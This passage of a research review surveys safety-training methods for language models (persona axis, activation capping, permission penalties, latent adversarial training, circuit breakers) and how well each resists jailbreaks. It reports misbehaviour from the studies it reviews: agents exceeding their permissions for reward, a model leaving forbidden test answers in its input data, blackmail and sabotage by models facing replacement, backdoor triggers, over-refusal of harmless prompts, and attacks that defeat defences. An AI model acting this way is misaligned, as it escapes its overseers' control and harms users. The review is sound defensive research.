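Here $r_i$ is the vector for role $i$ and $N$ is the number of role vectors. Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma had nearly the same main directions, and moving pretrained models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Later training seems to select a character that already largely exists.

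Lu and colleagues tested how well three models stay in that character by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three stayed close to the Assistant when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but it hardly predicted the change since the previous response. So the drift seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, and less on where the model was before.

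Models further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone doesn't make a model harmful, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant and the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it changes an activation $h$ to

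$$h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest position on the axis that they allow. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activation is at 3, the formula adds 2 along the axis. If the activation is at 7, nothing changes.

Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Many jailbreaks still worked, since they had succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time before capping. Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In one, Llama without capping drifted into endorsing a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the user's serious distress and suggested contacting other people.

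Lu and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant character. This supports both expectations about reach, because a default character can influence responses to a huge range of requests that no safety example covers, but an emotional conversation can weaken it even when the user isn't trying to get round the safety training. The study can't show how much of the default character comes from safety training, because developers also shape it with many other kinds of data.

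### Permissions, rewards and new tasks

A model can also learn to respect limits on one job and carry this over to others. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within its permissions but would get more reward for if it exceeded them. In one task, the agent had a fixed allowance of requests to an outside service, and going over it produced more real output. The instructions stated the limits clearly.

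Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. One received only the task reward $R$. The other received $R-1$ if it had broken a limit at any point, and $R$ otherwise. If the best permitted strategy earns 0.7 and the best violation earns 1, the penalty lowers the violation's reward to 0, so complying earns more. The table shows the results on new versions of the outside-service task.

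| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations that earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done when the allowance was larger | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The last row matters because a model could avoid violations by always using the service very little. The model trained with the penalty made good use of the larger allowance, so it had learned to follow the permission it was given.

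This behaviour carried over to new wordings and to a new rule that gave each account its own limit. It also carried over to a different kind of work, which Shen tested with release tasks whose rules for evidence or approval could change partway through. On 32 such tasks, the model trained with the penalty completed 89.1 per cent of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent for the model trained on reward alone. In a harder version, where an approval created new obligations, the rates were 62.5 and 27.1 per cent. Some of each gap may come from damage done by the reward-only training, so comparing the penalty-trained model with the original model would better measure how far the safety training reached.

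Training on reward alone also increased violations in new scenarios and sometimes produced them on tasks where the original model had shown none. In one example from an outside benchmark, a model trained only on resource tasks left forbidden test answers in its input data, while the original model removed them. Even when only a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations, continued training raised the rate of profitable violations on the outside-service task to 97.9 per cent.

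### Whether good behaviour spreads as readily

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for a beneficial counterpart to emergent misalignment. They replaced 5 per cent of a reinforcement learning mixture with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The comparison model received the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture.

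Training on the health conversations improved scores on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain but still far from a perfect score. The gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could be due to chance.

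The researchers ran further controls on a model trained with conversations from many fields. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the gains disappeared, so the gains depended on the reward and not just the topics. The model trained with the original reward refused more often than its comparison model, at 23.9 against 13.2 per cent on the alignment tests and 2.7 against 1.5 per cent in everyday chats. But on prompts that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

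This spread is hard to compare with that of bad behaviour. Misalignment usually starts near zero, so even a small increase stands out, whereas good behaviour often starts near the maximum. On one set of alignment questions, the health conversations raised the score only from 0.940 to 0.983, but that closed about 70 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

GPT-4o had been aligned before the harmful training, so it had a default to return to when a few good examples repaired it. The repair is therefore weaker evidence that good behaviour spreads easily than it may look. It may also be incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can reduce or remove emergent misalignment on existing tests while leaving the model still misaligned in particular contexts.

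### Training on reasons and principles

Demonstrations of good behaviour can fit many different rules, so explaining the reasons for the behaviour could help a model learn the intended one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using scenarios that tempt an agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They attribute Claude 4's failures in such scenarios to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. This is the same kind of gap as the agentic misalignment that had persisted after chat-style training.

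Claude Sonnet 4 first trained on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, with responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

In a dataset much less similar to the test, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document describing the model's intended character. The rewriting may have improved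 more than the reasons given in the responses, so its effect can't be attributed to them alone.

Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried to make the model predict better behaviour from AI in general by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although neither targeted the test scenarios.

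A controlled experiment shows that documents explaining a set of preferences can change what a model later learns from identical examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same preferences about cheese in different ways. One set attributed the preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions in politics.

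The researchers used the same approach to teach models principles about self-preservation, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations and tested them as company email agents that might soon be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates less, to 48 and 14 per cent. With much more fine-tuning data, however, the two methods did about equally well on Qwen3.

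They also compared explanations with more detailed rules, using documents of the same length. Both worked better than a short list of rules. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, explanations reduced the rate of this failure from 20 to 2 per cent, while more detailed rules reduced it to 12 per cent.

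*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to apply the principles it is given instead of learning one fixed set. Each training prompt comes with a random selection of principles, and the model drafts a response, criticises it against them and revises it. The tests use principles and subjects absent from training, so they measure whether the habit of checking a response generalises. The trained model still needs someone to supply principles that suit its situation.

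## Training methods meant to cover more of the representation space

Training on reasons and principles relies on good behaviour generalising to situations missing from the training data. Other methods act more directly on the model's internal states. Recovery training does this for late positions, and repairing selected experts does it for particular blocks of weights. The methods below are meant to cover more of the representation space.

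Each method also tests how far ordinary safety training reaches. If a safety-trained model gives harmful answers in some set of states, and training aimed at those states stops the harmful answers, then the earlier training was incomplete there, though it may still have had a considerable effect.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches among activations instead. This search takes much less compute because it can adjust activations by any small amount along a gradient, whereas text changes one whole token at a time.

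Let $f$ be the early layers, which turn a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g$ the later layers, which turn those activations into predictions. If $L$ is the loss on a good response $y$, the basic objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the good response least likely. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that response likely despite the change.

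Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The inner search looks for a change to the activations that produces a particular harmful answer. Each round starts with a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The algorithm holds the weights fixed and takes several gradient steps on the activations to make the harmful answer more likely. If the change grows longer than $\epsilon$, the algorithm shrinks it back to that length. With $\epsilon=6$, for example, it multiplies a change of length 7.5 by 0.8. It then holds the change fixed and updates the weights to favour the refusal. Also training on harmless conversations helps preserve the model's usual behaviour.

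This training directly covers only small balls around the activations of the training prompts. If a disguised version of a request produces an activation 20 units away, a ball of radius 6 does not contain it. Sheshadri and colleagues changed activations at only four layers and only at the prompt tokens, so they also left out disturbances that begin partway through a response. Even inside a ball, a search of a few steps can miss the worst state. Shared weights may extend the training's effects beyond the balls, but the objective does not require this.

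In the 2024 results for Llama 3 8B, attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer succeeded 49 per cent of the time before training, 14 per cent after extra refusal training, and 7 per cent after refusal training with added changes to both the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the later activations. For jailbreaks written by another language model, the rates were 9, 14 and 3 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent.

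Their backdoor experiment bears more directly on rare states. They took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove this behaviour without using the trigger. A reward model scored the responses, giving higher scores to safer ones. For one trigger, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. Without the trigger, the repaired model scored about 4.3. LAT therefore removed much of the harmful behaviour even though the repair training never included the trigger, but the researchers had to know roughly what kind of bad response to look for.

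### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states behind a model's harmful answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that many inputs can lead to the same harmful answer, so a defence that disrupts these states does not have to anticipate every input.

They trained on two sets of text. For harmful text, the loss pushes the new activation $h'$ away from the original one $h$, and for harmless text it keeps the two close:

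$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h,h')\big)+c_r\,\|h-h'\|$$

The first term applies to the harmful text and the second to the harmless text. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the first term stops affecting training once $h'$ is at right angles to $h$. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls to half its starting value while $c_r$ rises from zero to match it. In much of the harmful text, the researchers left out the request and kept only the answer, because a model that sees the request may refuse and never enter the state they wanted to change.

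Across ten kinds of test, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 38 to 4 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 77 to 10 per cent for Mistral 7B. Llama's rate on translated requests fell from 19 to 3.5 per cent. General ability dropped by less than 1 per cent, but Llama's refusals in ordinary chats rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent. Protection still depended on the training data, as a model trained on only one category of harm did best on categories close to that one.

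Zou and colleagues achieved much of the benefit of circuit breakers without changing how the model represents harm. They trained a small classifier on the original Llama model's activations and stopped any response it flagged. On five of the tests, this cut the average rate of harmful responses from 33 to 7 per cent, while circuit breakers cut it to 3 per cent. As with low-resource languages, harm was often detectable in the model's activations even when the model did not refuse.

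The loss also specifies only where the new activation should *not* point, so the model may produce nonsense. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that garbled or repetitive outputs made up 14.5 per cent of the responses of a model with circuit breakers to plain harmful requests, 28.5 per cent for one set of role-play jailbreaks and 100 per cent for requests in a cipher. Nonsense withholds the harmful information, but it is a breakdown rather than a refusal, and a harmless request that triggers it gets no useful answer.

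### Wider data or wider disturbances

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with broader training data. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to produce prompts that might naturally precede a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect.

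They trained Llama 3 8B on these prompts alone, on the original prompts with changes to the input embeddings, and on both together. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which each kind of attack succeeded. A higher XSTest score means the model helped with more of the test's prompts.

| Training | Optimised added text | Random changes to the text | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
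|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chat model | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 | 64 |
| Targeted LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44 | 62 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| Embedding changes only | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 | 64 |
| Broader prompts only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 | 64 |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 | 64 |

LAT and circuit breakers both failed on more than nine in ten requests when the prompts were natural but unfamiliar. Training with embedding changes alone did little better. Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the change, so a small radius can't explain this result. The search moves in whatever direction most quickly produces the harmful answer, which may not be the direction in which unusual wording moves the activations.

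Broader prompts had the opposite weakness, leaving the model vulnerable to random changes in the text even though they fixed most of the failures on natural prompts. The two kinds of coverage therefore complement each other, but combining them lowered the XSTest score by 20 points. The high score for circuit breakers is not a fair comparison, because their training data included XSTest.

The gain on natural prompts may also not extend to new kinds of prompt, which could be much harder to defend against. Hu and colleagues generated the training and test prompts with the same method, though from different collections of harmful requests. Their combined method did reduce the success rate of jailbreaks written by another language model from 30 to 8 per cent, but LAT had already reduced it to 15 per cent.

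The quality of the extra data mattered as much as the amount. After training on 16 ineffective prompts per behaviour, meaning prompts that rarely produced a harmful answer, the model resisted 39 per cent of the diffusion-generated attacks. It resisted 46 per cent with one effective prompt per behaviour and 78 per cent with 16. This fits the experiment on grammatical forms, where training on mixed wordings fixed a weakness that training on more refusals of commands would probably have left.

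### More varied disturbances

LAT usually finds one harmful change at a time. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for 64 at once without specifying any harmful answer. Each change is a direction added at layer 10, and $c_k$ is the average shift it causes at layer 20. The search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$, which is the sum of its singular values. For two shifts of length 1, this sum is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the search favours shifts that are large and different from one another. The outer step then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 changes.

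The table compares this method with targeted LAT. The first two result columns give average harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others give percentages.

| Model | Training | Translated requests | Requests disguised as code | Harmless prompts refused | General tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 | 79.4 |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
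| | Varied changes | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| | Targeted LAT | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 61.9 |
| | Varied changes | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 34.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| | Targeted LAT | 11.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 56.8 |
| | Varied changes | 6.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 57.3 |

Targeted LAT transferred fairly well to other languages but barely to code. Three other versions of LAT had the same gap. The varied search did much better, perhaps because some of its directions made the model answer in code, which unintentionally brought that region into training. In a further test on Qwen, 64 very different directions worked as well as a full set of 512, so variety seems to matter more than the number of directions.

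As a side effect, the rate of refusing harmless prompts nearly doubled in Llama and more than doubled in the other two models. The training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the collection used to measure this rate, so the rate could be higher on other kinds of harmless prompts. Making the changes larger helped only up to a point, after which refusals of harmless prompts rose and protection got slightly worse.

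*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) applied LAT without training on any harmful requests. It trained models to disagree with 66 statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people", while the inner search pushed them towards agreement. Harmful responses from Qwen3 8B fell to nearly zero on plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The starting model had already learned to refuse many harmful requests, so the training probably strengthened or widened an existing behaviour.

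The controls cast doubt on whether the model had acquired a better character. Versions trained with the labels shuffled, or reversed so that the model agreed with the bad statements, also eventually reached low rates of harmful responses, though they lost far more general ability. A low rate of harmful responses can therefore come from damage to the model as well as from something it has learned about safety. The correctly labelled version kept its scores on general tests because training stopped after 30 steps, when those scores were about to fall. It refused 66 per cent of a difficult set of harmless prompts, compared with 53 per cent for the original model and 99 per cent for the model trained with standard LAT.

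### Reasoning about harmful concepts

Yang and colleagues asked whether training small corrections to a model's activations would make it safe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. One of the methods they tested, ReFT, changes an activation $h$ to

$$h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

$R$ projects the activation onto a few learned directions, and the formula replaces the resulting values with $Wh+b$. The other method, LoFiT, adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The researchers trained both methods on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 60,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

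They then rewrote the training responses using a method they call COCA (concept concentration). In each rewritten response, the model first names the concepts in the request, checks whether any are unsafe, and only then answers or refuses. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after training on the original and the rewritten data.

| Model | Method | Responses | Plain harmful requests | Six kinds of jailbreak, average | Code jailbreaks |
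|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoFiT | Original | 2.5 | 44.9 | 77.0 |
| | LoFiT | With reasoning | 0.0 | 10.4 | 36.0 |
| | ReFT | Original | 6.0 | 44.3 | 83.0 |
| | ReFT | With reasoning | 0.7 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoFiT | Original | 6.0 | 40.0 | 66.5 |
| | LoFiT | With reasoning | 0.0 | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| | ReFT | Original | 6.5 | 39.5 | 72.0 |
| | ReFT | With reasoning | 2.7 | 20.6 | 46.0 |

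With the original responses, the corrections worked on familiar requests but failed badly on jailbreaks. Adding reasoning cut the jailbreak success rates by about half to three quarters, although code-based jailbreaks still often succeeded. The reasoning had no obvious drawback in Qwen's LoFiT version, whose refusals on XSTest fell from 33 to 21 per cent. For Llama with LoFiT, the average score on mathematics and coding was almost unchanged, at 44.3 compared with 43.6.

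The specific reasoning seems to matter, because every kind of jailbreak succeeded more often when Yang and colleagues replaced the named concepts with a stock phrase about ethical guidelines. But COCA started from a pretrained model, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is a stronger baseline. The chat version gave harmful responses to 68.5 per cent of the code jailbreaks, compared with 36 per cent for COCA, while on the other five kinds the two models averaged about 4 and 5 per cent. COCA's advantage over ordinary safety training was therefore almost entirely on code.

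Yang and colleagues also try to explain why the corrections fail with a theorem that no edit can remove all information about harm with less distortion than erasing the whole activation. The theorem is false as stated. If an activation has two independent coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for topic, replacing the harmfulness coordinate with its average removes all information about harm, leaves the topic intact and distorts the activation less than erasing both. The error in the proof is to treat a quantity that is independent of harm as if it were constant once harm is known. Harm may well be entangled with other concepts in real models, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

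### Why good results cannot certify untested states

A test samples prompts or disturbances from a particular source. If a model passes 300 independent tests, that is decent evidence that its failure rate on that source is below about 1 per cent. The result puts no limit on the failure rate for prompts from another source, and someone trying to jailbreak the model can choose the source.

Hu and colleagues separate two errors that a defence can make. It can fail to find the worst disturbance near a training prompt, or its training prompts can fail to represent the prompts people will actually use. Improving the inner search reduces only the former. For the latter, they prove that

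$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\kappa$$

where each $R$ is the average worst-case loss over real or generated prompts, $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss, and $\kappa$ measures how far the generated prompts are from the real ones in distribution. If $M=1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, a measured loss of 0.02 is compatible with a real loss of up to 0.22. Nobody can calculate $\kappa$ for all the prompts that people might write, so the theorem explains why better coverage should help without providing a guarantee.

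Testing activations directly does not avoid the problem, because there are too many to test. In 4,096 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1 per cent multiplies its volume by about $5\times10^{17}$. Most of those extra states may never occur, but random sampling is also poor at finding the dangerous ones. In one run by Chen and colleagues, 17 per cent of responses were harmful under random directions, compared with 72 per cent after two steps of optimisation. They also point out that adding a vector to an activation moves it only in a straight line, while real jailbreaks probably move activations in more complicated ways.

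A model that resists an attack in one test can still fail against a stronger version of the same attack. Zou and colleagues reported that optimised input embeddings succeeded against their circuit-breaker models only 10 to 16 per cent of the time. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) raised the success rate to 100 per cent with a few simple changes to the attack.
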